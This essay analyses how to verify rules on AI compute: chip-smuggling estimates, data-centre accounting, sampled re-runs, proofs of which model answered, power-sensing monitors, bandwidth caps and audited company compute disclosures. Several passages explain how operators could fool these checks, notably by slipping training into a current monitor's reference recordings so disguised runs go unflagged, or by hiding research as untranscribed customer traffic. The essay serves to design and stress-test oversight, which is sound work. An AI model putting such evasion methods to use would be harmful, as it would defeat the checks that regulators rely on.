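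Estimates of the whole trade are far larger. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites 140,000 smuggled chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, for 2024 alone. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents, that is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 3,000 times what Kondi could document. The gigawatt figure comes from a model of chip production and destinations that their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells to clients, so outsiders cannot easily check it. It excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the American rules.

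These figures do not contradict each other. Kondi's count of 500 chips includes only those that appeared explicitly in the available documents, and Kondi concluded that the true volume is almost certainly higher. Documented cases raise the minimum number of chips that smugglers must have moved, but they do not limit the maximum. The SemiAnalysis method is closer to what an upper bound requires, because it starts with the chips that factories made and traces where they went. But its figure of "more than 1.5 gigawatts" is also a minimum, so neither source provides a residual.

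Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and the American government suspects one of Megaspeed's senior executives of being a Chinese spy. Even if unproven, the suspicion matters to a verifier because a state can hide chips, falsify paperwork and absorb losses on a larger scale than a commercial smuggler can.

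If Grunewald is right, a small error in the hidden share makes a large difference to the total. Suppose V is the compute that Washington can see, made up of legal imports and Chinese-made chips. Including the Chinese-made chips is generous, since Chinese factories don't report to Washington. If s is the share of the total that Washington can't see, the total is V / (1 − s). That is 1.7 times V when s is 40 per cent, twice V at 50 per cent, and 2.5 times V at 60 per cent. Perfect location checks on newly licensed chips would make V more precise but provide very little information about s.

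If location rules make smuggling slower and more expensive through tracking, China will have less compute than it otherwise would, even if nobody knows how much. That may be enough for a government that only wants to hinder a rival. A government that intends to slow its own developers because it believes it has a safe lead would also need an estimate of the rival's total compute, which would have to start from the number of chips made worldwide.

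## Rules on what monitored chips may run

A chip in Johor can pass every location check while training a model that nobody has approved. A regulator who also cares what chips run might therefore require the chips in a particular data centre to run only approved models. A chip the regulator doesn't know about could break this rule if it were in the building, but a chip elsewhere could not, so the regulator doesn't have to search the country or the world. The regulator needs complete records of which chips are in the building and everything those chips ran. A rule about everything that one company runs would reach further, and would depend on the company's own disclosures.

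Inspectors can compile the first record by counting the chips in each data centre in person, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes. The paper also proposes that inspectors set up cameras to make sure that no chips leave. The same cameras would show new chips arriving.

The second record supports Baker and colleagues' subgoal 2.A, which requires the declarations to cover all use of the known chips. Scher and Thiergart propose compiling it through compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did and the verifier tests the register. The operator must then show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

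An operator could still run the approved models on unlisted chips in another building and record that work in the monitored hall's register, freeing the hall's own chips for something else. The verifier can prevent this by tying each job to the machine that ran it, without having to find the unlisted chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete design, proposes doing this with sensors on the network cables inside the building.

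### Re-running a random sample

The most direct test of a declared job is to repeat it. In the draft's design this takes three steps:

1. While the chips work, devices on the network cables, called taps, copy the traffic. The operator keeps the copies. The verifier receives only a hash of each, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the copy.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the matching copies.
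3. A sealed set of computers with no outside connection repeats the declared computation and reports only what both sides agreed in advance, such as whether the results match.

The sealed computers are the hardest part because the operator must be sure they will not leak its model or its customers' data, and the verifier must be sure the operator has not rigged them. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". The draft tries to avoid the problem by having several simple devices from different suppliers repeat the critical steps, so that each side can rely on its own devices.

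The sample can be small. If a share f of the declared work is false, and false work always fails when the verifier repeats it, then a verifier who checks n random samples will catch at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1 per cent of the work is false, 300 samples give a 95 per cent chance of catching a case. If 0.1 per cent is false, the same chance requires about 3,000. The number of samples needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre, which makes the method attractive for large ones.

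Honest work sometimes fails the check too. Two chips may round numbers differently, and the draft also mentions stray bit flips and errors in the checking software. The parties therefore need a procedure for investigating mismatches in place before the first one occurs. Otherwise the verifier may treat a fault as a violation, or a cheat may pass off a violation as a fault. A more basic limit is that the verifier can sample only work that the operator declared, so taking more samples does not reveal work missing from the register.

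### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof can replace the repeat run. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider first commits to a model by publishing a fingerprint of its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The provider can then prove that this model produced each response (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). The proof is a zkSNARK, a short mathematical certificate that a computation was done correctly, and it reveals nothing about the weights.

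Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token (a word or part of a word). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, and that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, once per model. It also reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 megabytes and that an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving 1,000 tokens from this model previously took 14.3 hours, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve needs about nine seconds.

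This is a large improvement, but proving a reply still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. At the lower figure, a hall of 1,000 busy chips would need 72,000 more to prove everything it did. Proving one reply in a thousand, chosen at random after the replies had gone out, would take 72 extra chips. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) specifies that the comparison is with prefill, the stage in which a model reads a whole text at once. Writing text usually takes more GPU time per token, so the multiple for written replies is probably lower.

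Song also objects that FlashProve proves a whole-number version of the model, whereas customers are served a floating-point version. The two can diverge on long texts, and an honest provider may then be unable to produce a proof. Song's own system works with the model as served and proves a random sample of the steps in each reply. At the default setting of 315 samples, a provider could skip almost half the computation and still pass. Song accepts this because the most likely cheats, such as swapping in a cheaper model, corrupt nearly every step. Reducing the share that a provider could skip to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and 6.6 times the work. *Sable* (2026) describes another system, whose proofs are larger (134.8 mebibytes for 4,096 tokens) and do not hide everything about the computation. It is suited to auditing models whose weights are already public.

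Constantin reports that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. Regulators would still need the accounts of chip-hours, with the proofs as evidence for one of the entries, because a provider could prove every reply it sent during the day and train a forbidden model on the same chips at night. Song also points out that a proof in FlashProve-Next shows that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU carried it out.

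### Sensing the work from outside the chip

The verifier also needs evidence about the hours when the operator says the chips were idle. A sensor that measures electric current can provide it, because chips draw current in different patterns when they are idle, running inference or training.

Kimpson tested this on one Nvidia H200, with a small model of 168 million parameters. A probe around the chip's supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current, which Kimpson split into five-second windows. Software learned the patterns of the declared work (idling, reading prompts and writing text) from some of the recordings, then scored each new window by how much it differed from those patterns. Kimpson gave the software no recordings of model training. Kimpson set the threshold for flagging a window at the score that 5 per cent of windows exceeded in a separate recording of declared work. To avoid alarms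 from isolated spikes in the score, the monitor raised one only after three of five consecutive windows had crossed the threshold.

The monitor still detected at least 99.9 per cent of windows of training when Kimpson mixed the training with permitted work or disturbed its rhythm. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training, from five seconds to four minutes long, among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

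Kimpson monitored one chip and got one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a hall of 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. The verifier would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising one together, as they should during a large training run. Nobody yet knows how well that would work, because the test covered only one chip. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The chip ran inference for only 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but that is too short a period to rule out a rate as high as six an hour during inference.

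#### Why a bad recording can go unnoticed

The monitor depends on its reference, which is the set of recordings of declared work. Kimpson found that a faulty reference can make the monitor fail in two ways. The first is that it raises alarms on honest work. When the reference contained only text-writing, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip sat idle. This made the monitor useless, but a verifier would have noticed the problem at once.

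If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can fail without anyone noticing. The threshold is the score that 5 per cent of the reference windows exceed, so once training supplies about 5 per cent of them, the threshold rises into the range of scores that training produces. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to 340 clean ones. The monitor then missed every window of the disguised run that most resembled declared work. The higher threshold also made false alarms on honest work rarer, so the monitor would have appeared to be working well.

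An obvious precaution is to run known training and see whether the alarm goes off. The monitor would have passed this test, because it still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training. Kimpson recommends testing with work that resembles the declared kind as closely as a cheat's would. Inspectors should also witness the recording of the reference and spread it over several days, since with a reference from a single session the monitor flagged 29 per cent of honest text-writing on other days.

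An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Non-AI work and a run that computed model updates but discarded them all set off the monitor as readily as training did. Earlier studies tried to identify training itself. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy on unfamiliar models. Their detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 per cent against a disguise that was not among their examples, though a second test brought it back to at least 98 per cent. Kimpson's method needs no list of disguises, but Kimpson did not test it against an operator who adapts to the monitor.

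#### Power meters and network taps

Sensors can also cover more than one chip. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use a record of power use to derive an upper bound on the amount, rather than the kind, of hidden computation that could have run. The bound is much tighter if the verifier can re-run the declared work, because the verifier can then subtract that work's power use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same researchers try to detect training from the power draw of a whole data centre, so far only in simulations.

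Network traffic is also informative, but only when measured inside the building. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that this traffic stays on the internal network. Little traffic passes through the outside connection, and an operator can eliminate it. The verifier therefore has to install its taps among the racks, with the operator's consent.

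Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that power readings could reliably classify workloads if a determined state tried to disguise them, unless the verifier also had temporary access to the code. Kimpson's results make such sensing look more promising, but they involved only a single chip and a small model, which is very different from the case Scher and Thiergart considered.

### A month in a hall of 1,000 chips

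Suppose the rule covers a hall of 1,000 H100s. In 30 days they have 720,000 chip-hours, and at the end of the month the verifier draws up this account:

| Entry | Chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inference on approved models | 590,000 | 300 randomly chosen chip-hours, all of which passed a re-run |
| Idle | 85,000 | Current sensors |
| Switched off or under repair | 15,000 | Rack power meters and repair records |
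| Unexplained | 30,000 | None |
| Total | 720,000 | The inspector's count of chips, times 720 hours |

A single 30-hour failure of the monitoring system on all 1,000 chips could account for the last 30,000 chip-hours. The verifier can investigate, but missing hours are harder to recover than missing chips. An inspector may find a missing chip in a storeroom weeks later, but nobody can go back and watch the chips during the failure. The operator has the best chance of showing what the chips were doing if the network taps kept working and the verifier already holds the taps' fingerprints.

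Even after 300 successful re-runs, the verifier can be only 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the declared inference was false, which still allows up to 5,900 falsely declared chip-hours. Adding the unexplained 30,000 gives about 36,000 chip-hours that the operator could have spent on something forbidden. This figure relies on the current sensors. If their reference were corrupt, the verifier would have to add the 85,000 idle chip-hours, for a total of 121,000.

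At full speed, an H100 performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 36,000 chip-hours could supply at most 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The unexplained hours could therefore be enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. A real run would achieve perhaps half of full speed or less, but a verifier who wants a ceiling should assume full speed.

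Whether this is acceptable depends on which violation the regulator fears. If it is a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, one month's unexplained chip-hours would supply about 1.3 per cent of the compute needed. But an operator can pause a training run and resume it later, so the unexplained hours can add up across months. At 36,000 chip-hours a month, they would reach 10^25 FLOP after about six and a half years.

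If a rule forbids all training, 36,000 unexplained chip-hours is far too many. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further training, takes far less compute than training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 120 chip-hours at full speed, so 36,000 chip-hours would be enough for 300 such jobs. The rule as written even forbids a single reply from an unapproved model, which might take a few chip-seconds. No realistic accounting could rule out a violation that small, so the regulator has to decide how large a violation matters and set the tolerance for unexplained hours accordingly.

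### Inference only, or training as well

Accounting for compute is simplest if the operator may not train at all, but researchers disagree about how far to rely on such a ban. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification from training verification. The first aims to show that monitored chips only run permitted models, which would support a pause on all training. The second checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a cap on FLOP, so that some of it can continue. The policy plan AI 2040 would begin with inference only and add verified training later.

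That order makes technical sense. Replies are short and separate, so a verifier can repeat one in seconds, while a training run may last for months. Kimpson's monitor also works best under a complete ban, because all training is then undeclared. If the operator may do some training, the monitor's reference recordings have to include it, and the monitor learns to accept it. When one kind of fine-tuning made up 7 per cent of those recordings, the monitor no longer flagged any part of another such run. A verifier that allowed some training would therefore need other evidence to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones. It could repeat random stretches of a run or require a cryptographic proof of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers such proofs.

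Lui warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on inference-only verification, while seeing some use in it and agreeing that training verification is arguably harder. Governments might agree to limit training but refuse to stop it, and tools that can only confirm a complete stop would not help verify that agreement.

Others want more detail than either approach strictly requires. According to the draft that proposes network taps, total FLOP and the split between training and inference are too coarse for many rules, such as a ban on using approved models for fraud. Its design therefore captures evidence of every job. This would allow checks on more rules, but would also record far more confidential material than a current sensor does.

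None of these tools is ready for use in a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, argues that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres run again. Even inference-only tools would be very useful, since they would let customers keep using existing models. It seems sensible to finish them first, provided that work on training verification starts early enough for it to be ready when governments want a limit instead of a pause.

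### Groups of chips with little outside bandwidth

Another way to prevent large training runs is to restrict how chips communicate, without checking what they compute. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry the text that goes in and out during inference, but not the updates that chips exchange when they train a model together.

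Training sends far more data between groups of chips than generating text does. If the group writes 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token, its output is 0.4 megabytes a second, so a limit of one megabyte a second would be more than enough. In training, each exchange of updates for a model of 70 billion parameters comes to about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. One exchange would take 39 hours under the same limit, and an ordinary training run makes thousands of them.

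An inspector can check the arrangement by following the cables, without access to any code. The verifier also has to rule out other communication channels, and the draft with the network taps proposes sensors for suspicious radio and acoustic signals. Scher and Thiergart describe another option, in which a secure processor beside each chip controls which other chips it may communicate with. An enclosure destroys the chip if anyone tampers with the hardware. They estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

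The main technical threat is progress in distributed training, which links distant groups of chips over slow connections by exchanging updates less often or in compressed form. If developers cut the traffic a hundredfold, the 39 hours would shrink to 23 minutes. The limit therefore needs a wide margin, and the verifier would have to review it as methods improve.

While the limit holds, each chip can be shown to belong to a cluster of at most 128 chips. This gives the verifier an upper bound based on positive proof, which is unusual. At full speed, such a cluster can perform 3.3 × 10^23 operations in 30 days and would need about two and a half years to reach 10^25. The limit would also make the monitoring failure in the hall of 1,000 chips much less worrying. Over 30 hours, the largest possible training run would have used 128 chips (3,840 chip-hours) instead of all 1,000 (30,000 chip-hours).

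The restriction does not enforce the rule about approved models, because a group of 128 chips could run an unapproved model or finish the fine-tuning job above in a few hours. It also proves nothing about chips elsewhere, such as those in a hidden cluster belonging to the same operator.

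## Duties on named companies

A company can follow the rules in its monitored data halls and still train a forbidden model in a building it rents through a subsidiary. A rule that applies to the company wherever its chips are would cover that building too. A violation might be that Acme trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without publishing a safety framework. To rule this out, the verifier needs an upper bound only on the compute that Acme owns, rents or uses through others.

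### Training thresholds in Europe, California and New York

Three laws attach duties to large training runs. In December 2026 they stand as follows:

| Law | Threshold | What the developer must report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks; training compute and energy use in a technical file; serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
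| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | A safety framework; a report on each new model; critical incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | A safety framework; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

California requires a safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's legislature amended its law to follow California's closely.

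Of the three, only the European law requires developers to report the number of FLOP. The Commission's guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate within 30 per cent. A developer could therefore report 0.93 × 10^25 in good faith for a model that took 1.2 × 10^25, and stay below the threshold. An error of that size would not put a model that used 10^27 FLOP below the threshold.

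The cloud provider and the developer's engineers could contradict a false report, because the provider knows how many chip-hours it sold and the engineers know which runs they launched. The Commission can demand documents and test the model, and California protects certain employees who report violations. People who have only the developer's publications can check much less. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in public documents from 12 model developers and could verify only 21 per cent of them directly from the released information.

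These laws still work on known developers even if an unknown one exists, because whether Acme published a framework doesn't depend on what someone else trained in secret. The unknown developer would escape them, but it would need about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed to reach 10^26 FLOP. In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board counted only a small number of companies with the computing power and resources to build the most capable AI models. The European duties apply to models that a developer puts on the EU market, which is hard to do secretly. In California the most likely unknown offender is a firm that trains a model for its own use. A legislature that wanted to be sure no such firm existed would need an upper bound on cluster size for the whole state.

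### Slowing research by moving compute

These laws require reports but do not limit how fast a company improves its models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose doing so by limiting the share of each company's compute that goes to capabilities research, the work of making models more capable. Companies would keep their chips but use more of them to serve customers and study safety. Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with an invented company:

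| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that later becomes training data | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more durable policy. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

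The company would first log every job it runs, measured in GPU-hours (chip-hours). A research entry records the job's owner, the type of chip it used and when, the code and datasets, and any further jobs or AI agents the job launched. An inference entry records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It also includes a transcript, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep one. A company could exploit that exception by disguising research as traffic from such a customer, which would leave no text for an auditor to read.

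The company then converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. An inaccurate conversion rate can distort the reported share. Suppose a company uses 100 new chips for research, each worth 2.5 H100s, and 250 H100s for customers. Research takes half the compute, but if the company counts each new chip as only two H100s, it will report 44 per cent. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish their conversion rates.

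A mixture of people and AI systems then classifies each job. Any job that benefits capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. The category covers training runs, experiments on algorithms and data, data generation and filtering, and any internal use of models for these purposes. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition, but they argue that the exact line matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains through permitted work.

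The company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects labelled as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random and weighted by compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project, though somebody would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

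Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under significant adversarial pressure.

IFP, an American think tank, proposes a version that would shift resources only if automated AI research passed a risk threshold. The regulator would need to know when a company had passed the threshold and where its compute went afterwards.

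### Compute outside the company's ledger

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the auditor's work into two tasks, much as Baker and colleagues did. The auditor has to check the compute they can see and make sure there is none they can't see. A log helps only with the first task, because a company will leave out any job it wants to hide.

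A company could do this by renting chips through a subsidiary or a friendly firm. It could also buy the results of computation instead of chip time. A supplier might generate training data on its own chips, or run and grade a model's practice attempts at a task, and sell the resulting data to the company. The company's log would show no chip-hours for this work, and the invoice would list only data. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on data from their own customers. Buying such data would then breach the agreement, but an auditor would still have to detect the purchase.

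Accountants test whether an entry is real by starting with the ledger and looking for the invoice. To test whether anything is missing, they start with invoices, bank payments and suppliers' records, and look for the matching entries in the ledger. An auditor of compute can use the second method.

Payments are the best place to start, because compute on this scale is expensive. At an assumed $2 a chip-hour, renting 60,000 H100s for a year costs about $1.05 billion. Spending records can also provide an upper bound. If the auditor can explain all but $100 million of a company's annual spending, and nobody rents out an H100 for less than $2 an hour, the remainder could buy at most 50 million chip-hours, or about 5,700 H100s running all year. This calculation fails if somebody else pays, for example an investor who provides computing time in exchange for shares.

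The supplier has its own copy of each cloud contract, and a company cannot easily alter both copies. Suppliers such as Oracle and Nscale already publicly disclose AI developers' largest commitments in their own documents, under their own rules, as the investor newsletter Cape Fear Advisors notes in *Adding It Up* (2026). Small contracts with many suppliers may not appear in those documents, so the auditor should have the right to ask suppliers directly.

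Power bills and chip deliveries provide physical checks. At the earlier rate of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents, 60,000 would draw about 60 megawatts. An auditor should notice that much unexplained power at a known site, but won't see the bill for an unknown one. Delivery records from manufacturers and server builders can reveal chips that the company bought and left off its asset register. Neither check would reveal the data supplier's chips, because the supplier owns them and pays for its own electricity.

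But someone inside the company has to use the purchased data, and that person may report it. The AI Futures Project thinks protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough to verify the allocation if the government imposed harsh penalties for cheating. It would still prefer auditors who work inside the company and have the same access as a privileged employee.

Current penalties are light. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about a thousandth of the cost of renting those 60,000 chips. Dean and Larsen would start by including the disclosures in the framework that SB 53 requires, then move them to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. They would also have each company explicitly declare that it was not using outside compute for capabilities research or mislabelling such research. Executives who had to sign that declaration would have a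 strong reason to investigate their own company first.

Auditing a company is easier than searching a country because a court can compel the company's suppliers, banks and employees to produce records, and most of them would gain little from lying for the company. Reliable records are harder to get from a foreign subsidiary or from a partner whose own business depends on the deception.

### What an error of 6 per cent allows

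Suppose a company has one million H100-equivalents, and its audited disclosure is wrong by 6 per cent of that total, or 60,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, these could perform roughly 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, more than seven times the Californian threshold.

The disclosure reports how the company divides its compute among uses, so this error does not mean that the company has a hidden cluster of 60,000 chips. If the whole error is in classification, all 60,000 are declared chips in known buildings, and the log lists their work under the wrong heading. The company's total would still be correct, and a limit on how many chips it may own would be unaffected. But the size of a classification error does not show how much compute is missing from the log. The auditor needs a separate figure for that, for example from spending records. The audit's designers also forecast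 the 6 per cent figure, rather than measuring it, and real audits may do better or worse.

A single secret training run of 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy 60,000 of the declared chips for a year and would stand out in the log however it was labelled. Thousands of small experiments with plausible safety labels would be much harder to spot, and they could still advance capabilities.

The error matters more for a cap on research. Under a 15 per cent cap, the company may use 150,000 of its chips for capabilities research. If it uses another 60,000 under false labels, the true share is 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than the rule allows. To be sure that the true share stays within 15 per cent, a regulator would have to limit the reported share to 9 per cent. But the share in the example was 66 per cent before reallocation, so a company that cheated this much would still have cut it by more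 than two thirds and slowed down considerably.

A minimum is less sensitive to missing compute than a cap. The AI Futures Project has proposed that companies use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose results and code they mostly publish. Suppose a company declares a million chips but has another 60,000 outside its ledger, all used for capabilities research. If it reported 25 per cent for safety and 15 per cent for capabilities, the actual shares would be 23.6 and 19.8 per cent.

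If the law set the safety minimum as a number of chip-hours instead of a percentage, the company would only need to prove that it had done the work. The drawback is that the company could do as much capabilities research as it could pay for.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives some reason to think this drawback could be tolerable. In Gan's economic model, a company can take compute for safety research from either customers or capabilities research. If development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, taking the compute from customers and spending it early lowers the chance to 51 per cent. The best rule Gan tested, which also cuts capabilities research, lowers it by less than one more percentage point. These results depend on assumptions about how much safety research reduces the danger, so they are a weak basis for dropping the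 cap.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, announced that the company had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment.

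To confirm the delay, outsiders have to check both that Anthropic did not pretrain the model during those weeks and that it would otherwise have done so.

To check that Anthropic did no pretraining during the six weeks, an outsider would need a complete log of its computing, including on rented chips, and its spending records to test whether the log left anything out. The outsider would also need to know how large a test run Anthropic permits before it counts as pretraining. The log would not have to be perfect. If Anthropic had one million H100-equivalents and 6 per cent of their work was in doubt, the doubtful chips could have performed about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in six weeks, or 9 per cent of a 10^27 FLOP pretraining run. The audit could therefore rule out most of such a run.

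Even a perfect log could not show that Anthropic had planned to start in November. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. The best evidence against this would be documents from before the decision, such as a training schedule with a November start date or a reservation of chips for the run. Interviews with the team could also help. Another commenter expected somebody to blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. That is plausible, but silence is weak evidence when few employees know the original schedule.

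Anthropic may already have people who could inspect the logs and the old schedules without exposing trade secrets. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. But the public would have to take the evaluators' word for what they found. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) makes this complaint about an assessment of Anthropic by the independent evaluator METR, which the public saw in heavily redacted form. For the training delay, the evaluators could at least publish which records they had checked, which sites those records covered and how much compute remained unexplained.

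A confirmed delay would be weak evidence of how much Anthropic had slowed down. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a delay of that length postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since research continues in the meantime. An outsider judging the effect would have to know how Anthropic used the chips intended for pretraining. Chips serving customers would add nothing to capabilities research, whereas experiments on better algorithms could help the next model improve faster despite starting later.

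Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Lifland predicts that keeping to this wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine such waits with a cap on research compute. To verify the wait, an auditor would have to check which model worked on each research job. If customers already had access to the new model, the auditor would also have to check that Anthropic's researchers were not using it through an ordinary customer account.

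## Training limits and compute caps: how small a hidden effort must be ruled out

Anthropic's promises cover only its own conduct, so it could keep them all while a laboratory that nobody had heard of trained a dangerous model during the delay. Governments that want to prevent such a model anywhere need a limit that binds everyone, and to verify that limit they need an upper bound on hidden compute.

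Suppose governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors find that all 500 data centres they visit comply. One hidden cluster that completes a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP still defeats the agreement, because it takes only one developer to build the model governments wanted to prevent.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the number of unmonitored chips matters more than their share of the total. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and inspectors had accounted for 99.9 per cent of them, the remaining 20,000 could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, 25 times the limit in the example. Scher and colleagues also doubt that voluntary enrolment would reassure anyone, since China and the United States would each assume that the other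 was hiding chips.

### Declarations, bans, caps and ratios

International limits on compute come in four main designs, which require the verifier to rule out very different amounts of hidden compute.

| Design | What breaks the rule | Hidden compute to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Advance declaration | Someone starts a large run without declaring it | Enough for one run at the declaration line |
| Ban on large runs | Someone trains a model above the limit | Enough for one run at the limit |
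| Compute cap | A country holds more than the cap | The cap, minus what the country has declared |
| Ratio between rivals | A country holds more than an agreed multiple of its rival's compute | That multiple of the rival's proven compute, minus what the country has declared |

Advance declaration can require the tightest bound of any design, even though it seems the mildest, because the threshold for declaring a run is usually lower than the threshold for banning one. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires developers to declare runs from 10^22 FLOP. One H100 could perform 10^22 operations in about ten months, and no search could rule out one hidden chip. Scher and colleagues accept that people with undeclared chips could exceed the lower threshold.

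A duty to declare training runs is easier to verify if it falls on known companies. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that companies operating in the United States register every training run above 10^25 FLOP with a federal agency. Auditors could check compliance using the same spending records and supplier contracts they would use for any other duty on a company.

Under a ban on large training runs, the tolerable amount of hidden compute stays the same as the industry grows. If the world's stock of chips doubles, inspectors have to account for a larger share of it to give the same assurance.

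A country under a compute cap can make its compliance easier to verify by staying well below the cap, since the verifier can then tolerate more hidden chips. Governments could also cap production. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow limits on the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

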